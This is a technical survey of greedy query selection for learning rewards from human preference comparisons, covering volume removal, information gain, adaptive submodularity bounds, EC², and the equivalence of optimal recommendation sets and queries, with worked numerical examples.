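An arbitrary local optimum doesn't guarantee any value of β. On the curve with hills of height 3 and 7, a search that stops on the lower hill has β = 0.43. If the other hill were 700 high, β would be 0.004, but the curve around the lower peak would look the same. Random restarts improve the odds of finding the higher hill, but they don't guarantee a value of β either.

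Volume removal gets around this because a query with two possible answers can't score above 0.5. If the learner expects the answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the query scores 0.32, which is at least 64% of the best available score, even if the search missed better queries. Restarting the search until the score reaches 0.25 therefore guarantees β = 0.5, and this only requires a query whose less likely answer has a probability of about 15% or more. When queries come from a pool, scoring all of them gives β = 1 without this check, though only relative to the best plan that uses the same pool.

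Unfortunately, two identical drives also pass the check, with the highest possible score and β = 1.

### Volume can fall while nothing is learned

The theorem bounds the mass removed before rescaling. Suppose the learner asks ten questions, each comparing a drive with itself. Under the logistic model, each answer halves every candidate's mass, so 1/1,024 of the volume is left after ten answers. No plan of ten two-way questions can remove more on average, because each question can remove at most half of what remains. The learner therefore removes as much volume as the best strategy, yet its posterior after rescaling equals its prior.

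A guarantee on volume removed is also easy to meet when the questions are good. Two evenly balanced questions remove 75% of the volume, already more than the 63% that the theorem guarantees after ten. A learner that asked those two and then eight that removed nothing would still satisfy the bound.

This is because volume removed can't exceed 1, so the first few questions account for nearly all of it. Later questions may narrow down the reward considerably while adding little to this total. With 1,024 equally likely rewards and a person whose answers are never wrong, a plan that halves the candidates ten times leaves one. The theorem guarantees that 30 greedy questions remove at least 95% of that plan's volume, but that could still leave about 52 candidates on average. Bounding the effort of finding the reward itself requires counting questions until only one candidate remains.

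### Counting questions when answers are never wrong

Without noise, each candidate reward gives an answer a probability of 1 or 0, so an answer eliminates every candidate that disagrees with it. Rescaling can't bring a candidate back, so removing volume always narrows the set of candidates. Greedy volume removal becomes generalised binary search, in which the learner always asks the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly. If the available questions can distinguish all the candidates, the search stops when one is left. Continuous weights fit this scheme only if the learner treats all weight vectors that give the same answers to every available question as one candidate.

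Bounds on the number of questions matter when the available questions split the candidates unevenly. They limit the average number of questions under greedy selection to a multiple of OPT, the average number under the best plan.

Golovin and Krause originally claimed a multiple of ln(1/p_min) + 1, where p_min is the prior probability of the least likely candidate. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) cites this as the strongest known bound. In 2017, Feng Nan and Venkatesh Saligrama pointed out a flaw in the proof. Golovin and Krause then published a revision that squared the multiple and required stronger conditions.

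Esfandiari and colleagues restored a single logarithm without the stronger conditions, but their bound also depends on n, the number of available questions. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) removed this dependence. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the constant in the resulting bound as 4.

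The table shows each bound for N = 1,000 equally likely rewards and n = 500,000 questions, assuming the best plan needs 10 questions on average.

| Source | Bound on the average number of greedy questions | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Golovin and Krause, original claim | OPT × (ln N + 1) | 79 |
| Golovin and Krause, 2017 revision | OPT × (ln(N − 1) + 1)² | 625 |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | (OPT + 1) × ln(n(N − 1)) + 1 | 221 |
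| Al-Thani and colleagues | 4 × OPT × (1 + ln(N − 1)) | 316 |

The 2022 bound doesn't worsen when a designer adds useless questions to the pool, but for these numbers the 2019 bound is tighter. All four values are far above 10 because the bounds must hold even for very awkward sets of questions.

Esfandiari and colleagues also point out that capping a benefit at a target preserves ordinary diminishing returns but not the adaptive kind. Capping is a natural way to turn a result about maximising a benefit into one about reaching a target, so such proofs can easily go wrong here. Golovin and Krause's revision still lists capping among the operations that preserve adaptive diminishing returns.

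Capping the benefit of questions can make returns grow where they otherwise wouldn't. Suppose one question is worth 2 points with probability 1/2, and 0 or 4 points with probability 1/4 each, so its average value is 2. A second question is worth nothing itself but reveals whether the first is certain to be worth 2. Whatever the answer, the first question's average value remains 2, so returns haven't grown. If the benefit is capped at 2 points, however, the first question is worth 1.5 on average to begin with, but 2 once the learner knows that its value is certain.

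Harris and Nagarajan then proved that the original claim is false in general, using an example small enough to check by hand. Four hidden switches are each independently on with probability 0.28, and the goal is to get one positive test result. Test a is positive if switch 1 or 2 is on, test b if 3 or 4 is on, and test c if 1 or 3 is on. These tests cost 1 each. A fourth test is always positive but costs 3.6.

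Tests a, b and c are equally likely to be positive at first, so a greedy learner may start with c. If c is negative, a and b each have only one unchecked switch left. The best plan starts with a and then b, which together check all four switches. Its average cost is 2.50, while the greedy order's is 2.88, or 15% higher. A slight change in the costs forces the greedy learner to start with c. A computer search found a larger example with a gap of 30%.

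The target benefit in these examples is 1. Since ln 1 = 0, both the original bound and its squared replacement would require the greedy learner to match the best plan exactly. It doesn't, so both bounds are false in their general form. The examples use tests with different costs, so they don't show whether the squared bound holds when every question costs the same. That hardly matters now, because the 2022 bound is lower whenever there are more than about 20 equally likely rewards.

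The logarithmic bound for reward identification did not depend on the long repair. Golovin and Krause credit Kosaraju and colleagues in 1999 and Dasgupta in 2004 with separate proofs that generalised binary search needs at most OPT times a factor that grows in proportion to ln(1/p_min). Only the exact factor and the extension to other covering problems were in doubt.

A very unlikely candidate makes ln(1/p_min) large. With a thousand equally likely candidates the logarithm is about 7, but lowering one candidate's prior probability to one in a billion raises it to about 21. Kosaraju and colleagues avoid this by raising very small prior probabilities to a minimum level before running the search. The multiple then grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, however unlikely some of them are.

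All of these bounds assume the person makes no mistakes. If they pick the wrong drive once, the learner permanently eliminates their true reward. Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps if the mistakes are independent, but not if the person misjudges the same pair the same way every time.

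## Why the greedy guarantee does not carry over to information gain

A guarantee on information gain would be more useful than the one on volume removal. Information gain measures how the posterior changes after rescaling, so ten comparisons of a drive with itself score zero. Bıyık and colleagues claimed a guarantee for information gain in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), but wrote in their journal article a year later that it has none.

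### What the 2019 proof establishes

The 2019 theorem assumes a finite pool of queries and no sampling error. It has the same form as the volume-removal theorem: greedy querying gathers at least 1 − ε times as much information as the best series of questions if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many. The proof is short. Adding a question never reduces the information that a set of answers gives about the reward, and this information has diminishing returns, so the bound follows from a known theorem about greedy selection.

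Both properties hold for a list of questions fixed in advance. If each answer depends only on the weights w and the query, the information from a list S is

I(w; S) = H(answers to S) − Σ H(answer to Q | w)

where the sum runs over the questions Q in S. A new question adds the same amount to this sum however long the list is. It adds less to the entropy of the answers when the list is longer, because the earlier answers help to predict the new one. So a greedy learner that writes out a questionnaire of k questions gets at least 63% of the information from the best questionnaire of that length, by a theorem that Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978.

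But the robot in the 2019 paper sees each answer before it chooses the next question. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, explain that diminishing returns hold on average over answers the learner hasn't seen yet, but can fail once it has seen a particular answer. They conclude that the guarantee applies only when the learner selects every query before observing any result. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, also report that no guarantee is known. Bıyık is an author of all four papers, so the later work is more a correction of the original theorem than a dispute between research groups, though no formal correction was published.

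The later papers are right about the comparison with the best adaptive plan, which is the one that matters for a learner that can adapt. But a weaker result still holds, because a greedy learner that sees the answers gathers at least 63% as much information as the best list of k questions fixed in advance. To see why, suppose the learner has already asked some questions greedily and seen the answers. Given those answers, the questions on the list still have diminishing returns among themselves, so at least one of them would add at least 1/k of what the whole list would add. On average, the list would add at least its original value minus what the learner has already gathered. Each greedy question therefore closes at least 1/k of that gap, which gives the 63% bound by the same argument as for volume removal.

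The missing comparison also leaves a gap in another theorem in the 2020 article. Bıyık and colleagues argue that a robot should collect demonstrations before it asks questions, because the questions it then chooses are at least as informative as those it would have chosen without the demonstrations. This is true of a single question, because the robot picks the most informative one available. For a series, the proof works only if the greedy choices are together at least as informative as any other series, and nothing guarantees that.

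### A rare answer can make a question valuable

An answer can break diminishing returns by making a later question more informative. For example, three rewards have probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the person never makes mistakes. One question separates the second reward from the third, and a person with the first reward would answer it like someone with the second. That answer has probability 0.99, so the question is expected to give only 0.08 bits of information. If an answer to another question first rules out the first reward, the remaining two are equally likely and the same question gives 1 bit, about 12 times as much.

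The question that separates the first reward from the other two is worth 0.14 bits. In 98% of cases, its answer identifies the first reward as the true one, which leaves the other question worthless. In the remaining 2%, the answer rules out the first reward, and the value of the other question rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. The other question is therefore worth 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 bits on average after this one has been answered, down from 0.08. Returns diminish on average, as the 2019 proof requires, but not after every answer, as adaptive submodularity requires.

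Volume removal does meet this requirement. The question about the second and third rewards removes 0.0198 of the volume at the start and 0.01 once the first reward is gone.

Greedy querying still does well in this example. It starts with the 0.14-bit question and finishes after 1.02 questions on average, which is the best possible. Starting with the other question takes 1.99 on average. More generally, when there is no noise, the information gain of a question with two possible answers is the entropy of its answer, which is highest when the two answers are closest to equally likely. Choosing questions by information gain is then equivalent to generalised binary search, so the same logarithmic bound on the number of questions applies.

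*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, by Golovin, Krause and Ray, states this equivalence without limiting it to two answers, but the equivalence can fail with three. Splitting the candidates 50/50/0 removes more of the volume on average than splitting them 70/15/15 (0.5 versus 0.465), but yields less information (1 bit versus 1.18 bits).

### Questions that are useful only together

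Golovin, Krause and Ray also construct a problem in which greedy information gain does very badly. In one concrete version, a person has one of 1,024 equally likely rewards, each numbered with ten binary digits. The person fills in a form and, with probability one half, reads its scale upside down. The learner can ask for any digit of the reward's number, but a person who misread the scale gives the opposite digit. A control question reveals whether they misread it. The learner can also ask whether the reward has a particular number, such as 7, and misreading the scale doesn't affect the answer.

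Asking the control question and then all ten digits always identifies the reward in 11 questions. But the control question alone gives no information about the reward, and neither does a single digit, since the answer is equally likely to be right or reversed. A learner that maximises information about the reward therefore asks about one number after another, and needs about 512 questions on average. With n combinations of reward and reading, the greedy learner needs on average at least n/(4 log₂ n) times as many questions as the optimal strategy, so no constant-factor guarantee is possible.

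Replacing entropy with another measure doesn't help, because the proof covers every greedy rule that scores a question only by the posterior it would leave over the rewards. A rule that picks at random among seemingly worthless questions could otherwise find a useful one by chance, so the construction includes an unlimited supply of dummy questions that are actually worthless.

*Active Collaborative Filtering* (Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin, 2003) describes the same problem in a system that recommends films and other products. Two questions may together change the predicted ratings dramatically while neither changes them alone, and a system that looks only one question ahead will miss the pair. The paper suggests looking several questions ahead, which takes more computation. Looking two questions ahead would solve the upside-down form example, because the control question and one digit together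 yield 1 bit. It would fail if it took two control questions, each useless alone, to find out how the person read the form.

These traps arise only when something besides the reward affects several answers at once, or when the learner cares about only part of what it could find out. In the logistic model, answers are independent given the reward, so a learner that seeks information about the whole reward gets diminishing returns from any fixed pair of questions. If neither question gives any information alone, asking both gives none either. The construction therefore doesn't directly describe the driving experiments, although real people may well misread a scale or favour the left-hand option throughout a session, which would affect several answers at once.

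Even when answers are independent, the greedy guarantee fails against adaptive plans. Suppose a person belongs to one of 1,024 types. Each type has its own long list of questions about separate details of the reward. People of that type answer them reliably, and everyone else answers by coin flip. Such a question yields about 0.001 bits before the learner knows the person's type, and 1 bit once the learner knows the person is of the matching type. Questions about the type itself are so noisy that each yields at most 0.09 bits, while unrelated questions yield 0.1 bits each and never run out, so the greedy learner asks unrelated questions forever. A plan that first asks a few hundred questions about the type gathers nearly ten times as much information over a long enough series. This example needs a reward with thousands of independent details, so it leaves open whether the gap can be nearly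 as large for a linear reward with four features.

### Cutting edges between classes

Golovin, Krause and Ray fix this problem with a new score called EC² (equivalence class edge cutting). The learner lists every hypothesis, which in the example is a reward plus a way of reading the form. It groups together hypotheses that it doesn't need to tell apart, which here gives one class per reward. It then draws an edge between every two hypotheses in different classes, weighted by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out the hypothesis at either end. The learner asks the question whose answer cuts the most weight on average, and stops when no edges are left, because all the remaining hypotheses are then in the same class.

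With 16 rewards and two readings, there are 32 hypotheses and 480 edges of equal weight. The control question rules out half the hypotheses, leaving one per reward and 120 edges, so it cuts 360 edges. Asking for a digit also cuts 360. Asking about a single reward cuts all 480 edges if the answer is yes, but only 60 if it is no, which happens 15 times out of 16.

| Question | Information about the reward | Edges cut on average |
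|---|---|---|
| Control question | 0 bits | 360 |
| One digit | 0 bits | 360 |
| "Is it reward 7?" | 0.34 bits | 86 |

EC² therefore chooses the control question or a digit, continues in the same way, and finishes in 5 questions, while greedy information gain takes 8.4 on average.

In this example the learner could also succeed by maximising information about the reward and the reading together, since each digit provides 1 bit of that information. That approach fails when most of the detail is irrelevant. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the learner only needs to know whether the last one is true, and each question tests one hypothesis. A single question is enough, but all 1,000 are equally informative about the full hypothesis, so the learner may ask roughly 500 others first. EC² asks the right question first, because its edges connect only the last hypothesis to the others.

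The total weight of the edges cut is adaptive submodular. From this, Golovin, Krause and Ray derive that EC² needs at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. Their derivation relies on Golovin and Krause's original covering theorem, whose general form Harris and Nagarajan later disproved. The 2022 bound of Al-Thani and colleagues gives a multiple of 4 × (1 + 2 ln(1/p_min)) instead. For 2,048 equally likely hypotheses, this raises the multiple from about 16 to about 65, but it still grows only logarithmically in 1/p_min.

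This way of handling noise treats each possible pattern of mistakes as a separate hypothesis. It works well if, say, exactly one answer is wrong and any two rewards differ on at least three questions, since the full set of answers then identifies the reward. Under the logistic model, however, any reward can produce any pattern of answers, so some doubt remains even after every question has been asked. In that case, Golovin, Krause and Ray group the patterns by the decision each would lead to, and try to identify the decision that the full set of answers would support.

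Their bound is not useful in that case. N two-way questions have 2^N answer patterns, and the rarest has a probability of at most 1/2^N. The original multiple is then at least 1.39N + 1, or about 43 for 30 questions, while asking every question takes only 30. *Near-optimal Bayesian active learning with correlated and noisy tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2017) develops a successor for noisy answers, called ECED, and proves an approximation bound for it using adaptive submodularity. ECED maximises a substitute for prediction accuracy that accounts for dependence between answers. It had strong results in tests that included learning preferences from pairwise comparisons.

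### Measuring how far diminishing returns fail

Another approach keeps the original score and measures how badly it violates the condition. Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, define the adaptive submodularity ratio γ. For a history h and a plan π of at most k further questions, they compare two quantities:

γ = minimum over h and π of [ Σ P(π asks Q | h) × Δ(Q | h) ] / Δ(π | h)

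The numerator adds up what the plan's questions are worth now, each weighted by the probability that the plan will ask it. The denominator is what the whole plan is worth. If questions gain value as the plan proceeds, the plan is worth more than this sum and the ratio falls below 1. It equals 1 for every history and plan length exactly when the benefit is adaptive submodular. Fujii and Sakaue prove that, for any adaptive monotone benefit,

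greedy value after m questions ≥ (1 − e^(−γm/k)) × value of the best k-question plan

so γ plays the same part as the fraction β did for an imperfect search.

In the example with three rewards, one plan asks the 0.14-bit question and continues to a second only if the first reward is ruled out. This plan is worth 0.161 bits. If each question is valued before any answer is known and weighted by its chance of being asked, the total is 0.141 + 0.02 × 0.081 = 0.143 bits, which gives a ratio of 0.89. No other history or two-question plan gives a lower ratio, so greedy querying is guaranteed 59% of the best plan's information instead of 63%. The second question's value rises twelvefold when the first reward is ruled out. Such a rise violates adaptive submodularity however rare it is, but this one lowers the guarantee by only four percentage points because it happens 2% of the time.

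On the upside-down form, by contrast, γ is 0 for information about the reward, because the control question and a digit each give no information alone but give 1 bit together. The guarantee is therefore 0% of the best plan's value. The example with 1,024 types shows that γ has no positive lower bound even when answers are independent.

A designer would need a lower bound on γ for their own robot and features. Fujii and Sakaue prove such bounds for choosing advertisements to spread influence and for selecting features in a statistical model, but not for reward learning. Calculating γ directly requires searching over all plans, which greedy querying was meant to avoid.

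A cruder check doesn't require that search. A two-way answer can yield at most 1 bit, so ten questions can yield at most 10 bits. If every question the learner asks scores at least 0.5 bits, whatever the answers so far, then on average its questions gather at least half as much information as the best plan of the same length. This holds even if the search for each question stopped at a local optimum. A question that compares two identical drives can't pass the check. The check stops being useful once the learner knows the reward fairly well, because questions that score 0.5 bits become hard to find.

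### A score for any measure of similarity

Ellis and colleagues generalise information gain by letting the designer choose a function f(w, w′) that is higher when two rewards are more alike for the purpose at hand. The learner looks for the question after which two rewards drawn from the posterior will be most alike on average. By Bayes' rule, this means maximising

Σ E[ P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′) ] / p̄(q)

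where the sum runs over the possible answers q, w and w′ are independent draws from the current posterior, and p̄(q) is the learner's probability of answer q. The learner needs only one set of samples from the current posterior to score every query, although it must compare them in pairs. Setting f to the logarithm of the posterior probability of w gives back information gain, which stretches the definition a little because f then depends on the data.

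Ellis and colleagues prove that greedy querying achieves at least 63% of the best plan's improvement if the expected similarity is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular. This follows directly from Golovin and Krause's theorem, so the hard part is showing that the condition holds. They don't show that any of the functions they test meets it, and they note that common scores in active reward learning do not.

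Even the simplest choice of f, which is 1 if the two rewards are the same and 0 otherwise, fails. In the example with three rewards, the question about the second and third raises the expected similarity by 0.02 at the start and by 0.5 once the first reward is ruled out. If f is instead 1 for any two hypotheses in the same class, the score depends only on the posterior over classes, so it has the same problem as the upside-down form. EC² avoids this problem because it counts edge weight before rescaling, so ruling out hypotheses raises its score even when the posterior over classes stays the same.

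### How information gain performs in practice

The experiments of Golovin, Krause and Ray are a fair test because they used pairwise choices with logistic noise. A learner had to identify which of four economic theories described a simulated person by asking them to choose between lotteries with payoffs of −10, 0 and 10 dollars. When each theory's parameters were fixed, information gain identified the right theory more often than random questions did, while generalised binary search did significantly worse than random. EffECXtive, a fast approximation to EC², did best and significantly outperformed information gain. When the parameters were also uncertain, information gain did marginally better than EffECXtive, and both did significantly better than random questions.

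EffECXtive has no better guarantee than information gain in the worst case. Its score is the expected rise in the sum of squared posterior probabilities, which equals the score of Ellis and colleagues when f only records whether two hypotheses match. It would also ask about one number after another on the upside-down form.

Myers and colleagues, who learned rewards from several people's rankings, also describe information gain as effective in practice and volume removal as far worse, despite its guarantee. Evidently, a method without a guarantee is more useful than one with a guarantee if it optimizes a better quantity.

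Ellis and colleagues found that information gain performed worse than their own scores on three tasks. In each, the learner asked about one setting and had to use the reward in another, such as learning where to hold a spoon with one robot arm and then feeding a patient with a different arm. Information gain led the learner to ask about weights that mattered little in the new setting. These results therefore mostly reflect a poor choice of target, and even a perfect plan for that target would have the same problem. On a task about the quality of Reddit comments, a score designed for one measure of similarity did worse on that measure than a score designed for another, and Ellis and colleagues suggest the greedy approximation as a possible cause.

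All these experiments compare greedy rules with one another or with random questions, so they don't show how far any of the rules falls short of the best plan. This would be easy to measure for short series. With a pool of 100 two-way queries and three rounds, a computer can find the best plan without trying every one by working backwards. It finds the best third question for each possible pair of earlier questions and their answers, then the best second question for each first question and answer, and then the best first question. This takes about four million score calculations.

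## Choosing questions for the decision they improve

Information gain treats all distinctions between rewards alike, including those that make no difference to what the robot should do. The expected value of information (EVOI) counts only the improvement in the final decision. If the learner had to stop now, it would choose the behaviour with the highest expected reward under its posterior. An answer may lead it to choose a different one. For a query S,

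EVOI(S) = Σ P(person picks x) × (best expected reward after that answer) − (best expected reward now)

where the sum runs over the options x in S. EVOI is never negative. It is zero if the same behaviour stays on top whatever the person answers.

EVOI takes a lot of computing. A list of 506 houses has 127,765 pairs to ask about, and for each pair the learner has to re-rank all the houses twice, once for each possible answer.

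### The best set to offer is also a best question

A shop that shows a customer several products has a simpler aim, which is that the customer should like the one they pick. The expected utility of selection (EUS) is the expected reward when the person receives the option they choose. If they never choose wrongly,

EUS(S) = average over w of the highest reward in S under w

EUS requires no re-ranking. The same score returns under the name qEUBO in methods for smooth rewards.

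Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, showed that the aims of offering good options and asking informative questions coincide at the optimum. If the person makes no mistakes, a set of k options with the highest EUS is also a k-option question with the highest EVOI.

*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives the full proof, which replaces any question S with a set of behaviours T(S). For each possible answer to S, T(S) contains the behaviour that the learner would choose after hearing that answer. If the learner offers T(S) directly, the person picks their favourite from it, which is at least as good for them as the behaviour the learner would have chosen after their answer to S. Offering T(S) is therefore worth at least as much as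 asking S and then deciding.

Asking a set is also worth at least as much as offering it, because the learner can always deliver the option that the person picked. So if S* has the highest EUS of all sets of its size,

value of asking S* ≥ EUS(S*) ≥ EUS(T(S)) ≥ value of asking S

for every other question S.

The converse fails in this example. A person has one of two equally likely reward functions. Policy A is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, written (10, 0). Policy B is worth (0, 10) and policy C is worth (6, 6). Without asking a question, the learner would choose C, for an expected reward of 6.

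| Pair | EUS if offered | Expected reward if asked | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| A and C | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| B and C | 8 | 10 | 4 |

Every pair reveals the person's reward, so all three pairs are equally good questions. For instance, if the person prefers C to A, the learner knows the person has the second reward and delivers B. But the best set to offer is A and B.

### Building the set greedily

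A greedy learner starts with the best single option and keeps adding whichever option raises EUS most. Here it starts with C and then adds A or B, reaching an EUS of 8 out of a possible 10.

EUS has diminishing returns when answers are noiseless, because a new option helps only if it beats everything already in the set, and a larger set is harder to beat. The classic result of Nemhauser and colleagues then guarantees that a greedy set of k options reaches at least

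1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

of the best EUS. This is 75% for two options and 70% for three, and it tends to 63% as k grows. By the equivalence theorem, the value of asking the greedy set is also at least this fraction of the best question's value. The guarantee concerns a single question, whereas the volume-removal bound covers a whole series.

However, the percentage depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Subtracting 6 from every reward in the example changes no decision and no EVOI, but the greedy set is then worth 2 and the best set 4, so the greedy set reaches only 50% of the best value, below the 75% bound. The bound doesn't apply here because it assumes that rewards are never negative. If we instead add 100 to every reward, even delivering C without asking anything is worth 106 out of 110, or 96%.

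The same reasoning gives a bound on EVOI that doesn't depend on where zero utility is set. The greedy learner starts with the best single option, which it would deliver without asking a question. At each step, adding all k members of the best set would close the whole remaining gap to the best EUS, so by diminishing returns at least one of them closes at least 1/k of it. After k − 1 additions, the greedy question has at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^(k−1) of the best EVOI. This bound is 50% for two options and 56% for three, and it also tends to 63% as k grows.

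### Query iteration

The replacement step in the proof also works as a search method, called query iteration. It starts with some set S, replaces it with T(S), and repeats until EUS stops rising. With noiseless answers, no step can lower EUS or EVOI.

In the example, query iteration improves the greedy set, A and C. The learner would deliver A to a person who picks A, and B to a person who picks C, so the new set is A and B, with an EUS of 10. Another step leaves this set unchanged, so it is a fixed point. At a fixed point, the option the person picks is also the one the learner should deliver.

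A fixed point need not be the global optimum, though. Suppose there are four equally likely rewards and four policies:

| Policy | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| F | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| G | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose query iteration starts with D and E, which have an EUS of 6. A person who picks D has reward 1 or 2, so D is then worth 6 on average, F and G are worth 4 each, and E is worth 0. D therefore stays, and E stays for the same reason. The search stops at 6, although the pair F and G has an EUS of 8. Swapping in a single policy wouldn't help either, because pairing D or E with F or G gives only 5.5. The pair D and E has an EVOI of 2, half that of F and G.

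Greedy choice finds the better pair by first picking F, which gives an EUS of 4, and then adding G, which raises it to 8. Adding D or E instead would raise it to only 5.5. Each method therefore succeeds where the other fails, and running query iteration from the greedy set cannot lower its EUS.

Query iteration from an arbitrary start guarantees only 1/k of the best EUS, again for rewards that are never negative. The worst fixed point is the best single behaviour, which offers no choice. Viappiani and Boutilier avoid this fixed point by starting with that behaviour and adding options that are best for randomly sampled rewards, provided each strictly beats those already in the set under its sampled reward. The starting set then has a higher EUS than the single behaviour, and no later step can undo this.

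### When people choose wrongly

If the person picks each inferior option with the same small probability, the equivalence theorem still holds for sets of at most k options. Under the logistic model, it holds only approximately, with a bounded error.

Suppose two options differ in reward by z, and write γ for how strongly reward differences affect choices. (The formula used so far has γ = 1.) The person picks the worse option with probability 1/(1 + exp(γz)), so the expected loss is

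z / (1 + exp(γz))

A larger difference between two options makes a mistake more serious but less likely. The expected loss peaks at 0.28/γ, when the options differ by 1.28/γ and the person chooses wrongly 22% of the time. The maximum is 0.46/γ for three options and about 1.1/γ for ten.

The set with the highest EUS under logistic answers is therefore worth at most this much less than the best question, and a step of query iteration can lower the value by up to the same amount. These losses could add up over several steps, so a program should keep the best set it has found. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) quotes an alternative limit on the loss, which multiplies the chance of a mistake by the whole reward of the new option. For two nearly tied options worth about 10 each, that limit is about 10, so the limit based on differences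 is far more useful.

But how useful the limit of 0.28/γ is depends on how it compares with the EVOI. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with five items, each with two features. An item's reward is w times its first feature plus (1 − w) times its second, where w is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| Item | First feature | Second feature | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.17 to 0.47 |
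| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.47 to 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | below 0.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | above 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | never |

With γ = 10, the best pair has an EVOI of 0.112 and the possible loss is 0.028, so the guarantee rules out most bad questions. With γ = 1, the best EVOI is 0.020 and the possible loss is 0.28, about 14 times as large, so even a worthless question would satisfy the guarantee.

Five of the ten pairs have an EVOI of zero at γ = 1. The learner would deliver item 2 without asking, and neither answer to any of these questions is reliable enough to change that choice. Several such answers together might change it, but EVOI measures the value of only one question at a time. A learner that stops when EVOI reaches zero can therefore stop too early, even though the same questions still have positive information gain.

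In simulations, greedy choice and query iteration were much faster than exact search. For pairs from the 506 houses, exact search for the highest EUS took 41 seconds, greedy choice took 0.06 and query iteration took 0.01. For sets of three from 187 rental flats, exact search took 98 seconds and greedy choice took 0.07. When simulated people answered without noise, pairs chosen greedily led to the best flat within about 10 to 15 questions, only slightly more than exact search needed.

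The greedy learner stalled on an inferior house in a few runs when answers about the houses were noisier (γ = 5). Query iteration from sampled starting sets did well in the same test, although it has the weaker guarantee. Viappiani and Boutilier conclude that the greedy guarantees may not be enough in practice.

### Questions about whole policies

A robot choosing how to act can't score every policy, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017) consider a robot that may ask its operator one question with k possible answers. The robot has a finite list of candidate rewards, each with a probability, and the operator always answers correctly.

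The robot could ask about anything, such as a goal, an action or a feature of the task, but it loses nothing by asking only which of k policies the operator likes best. Given any other k-answer question, it can work out the best policy after each answer and offer those policies instead. The operator's favourite of these is at least as good for them as the policy their answer would have led to, as in the proof of the equivalence theorem.

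To find good policies without listing them all, Zhang and colleagues represent each policy by x(s, a), the expected number of times it takes action a in state s. The policy's value under reward r is then the sum V_r(x) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a). Linear constraints ensure that these numbers describe a possible policy. No number can be negative, and the robot must leave each state as often as it enters it, counting a start there as an entry.

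The first policy in the query is the best one under the average reward. For each later policy, let b_r be the highest value under reward r among the policies already chosen. The new policy should maximise the average improvement over b_r, counting zero wherever it is worse. The program is

maximise Σ P(r) y_r, subject to
y_r ≤ V_r(x) − b_r + M(1 − z_r)
y_r ≤ M z_r
z_r is 0 or 1

where M is a very large number. Each switch z_r decides whether to count reward r. If z_r = 1, the first constraint limits y_r to the true improvement. If z_r = 0, the second limits it to zero. The solver turns on the switches for the rewards under which the new policy is better.

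In the example with policies A, B and C, the first choice is C, so b is 6 under both rewards. Adding A improves the first reward by 4 and worsens the second by 6. The solver sets the switches to 1 and 0, so the average improvement is 2.

The switches matter because a search by small steps could get stuck. A policy that flips a coin between A and B is worth (5, 5). It is no better than C under either reward, and small changes to the coin's odds don't help, so a hill-climbing search that starts there has no slope to follow. A mixed-integer solver can rule out many combinations of switches at once and still prove that it has found the global optimum, but in the worst case the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of candidate rewards.

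Solving k − 1 such programs after finding the first policy builds the greedy set exactly, so the 75% and 63% guarantees apply if no policy has a negative value. Zhang and colleagues' test problem gives a reward of −1 for unwanted rocks, which can make values negative. Those two guarantees therefore don't strictly cover the test problem, but the bound on EVOI does.

They also show that every policy in a best set is optimal for the average of some group of candidate rewards. Ten candidates form 1,023 groups, so a small problem has a manageable list of policies to consider.

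### From policies to short trajectories

Few people could compare two complete policies, each of which specifies an action for every state. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask the operator to choose instead between short trajectories that start from the same state. They look for a state where this choice should best predict which policy the operator would choose, by minimising the entropy that would remain about the choice of policy.

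For each policy in the original question, the robot picks a candidate reward under which that policy beats the others. It computes the best policy for that reward and shows the operator its first few steps. It doesn't show the original policies because each may be a compromise between several rewards and look unlike what any one operator would want.

The guarantee no longer holds after this replacement. Two policies may behave identically for the first four steps and differ greatly afterwards, so a four-step trajectory can't show which one the operator prefers. Starting from another state may help, but there may be no state from which short trajectories are a good substitute for the policies.

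The main test used a grid of 5 by 30 squares, in which a robot moved north, north-east or north-west and collected rocks. With probability 0.05, it moved in one of these directions at random. There were 5 or 10 equally likely candidate rewards, each favouring a different group of rocks, and the trajectories were four steps long. In one setting, every favoured rock was worth 1. In another, favoured rocks were worth 2 under half the candidates. In the last, they were worth 5 under one candidate and 1 under the others. Each result was an average over 40 trials with randomly placed rocks.

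With 10 candidates and two options, greedy policy questions had an EVOI close to that of the best policy question and took much less time to find. They always beat the best of 10 randomly sampled policy questions. When one candidate's rocks were worth 5, they also beat the best of 50, because random sampling rarely produced a policy that collected those few valuable rocks.

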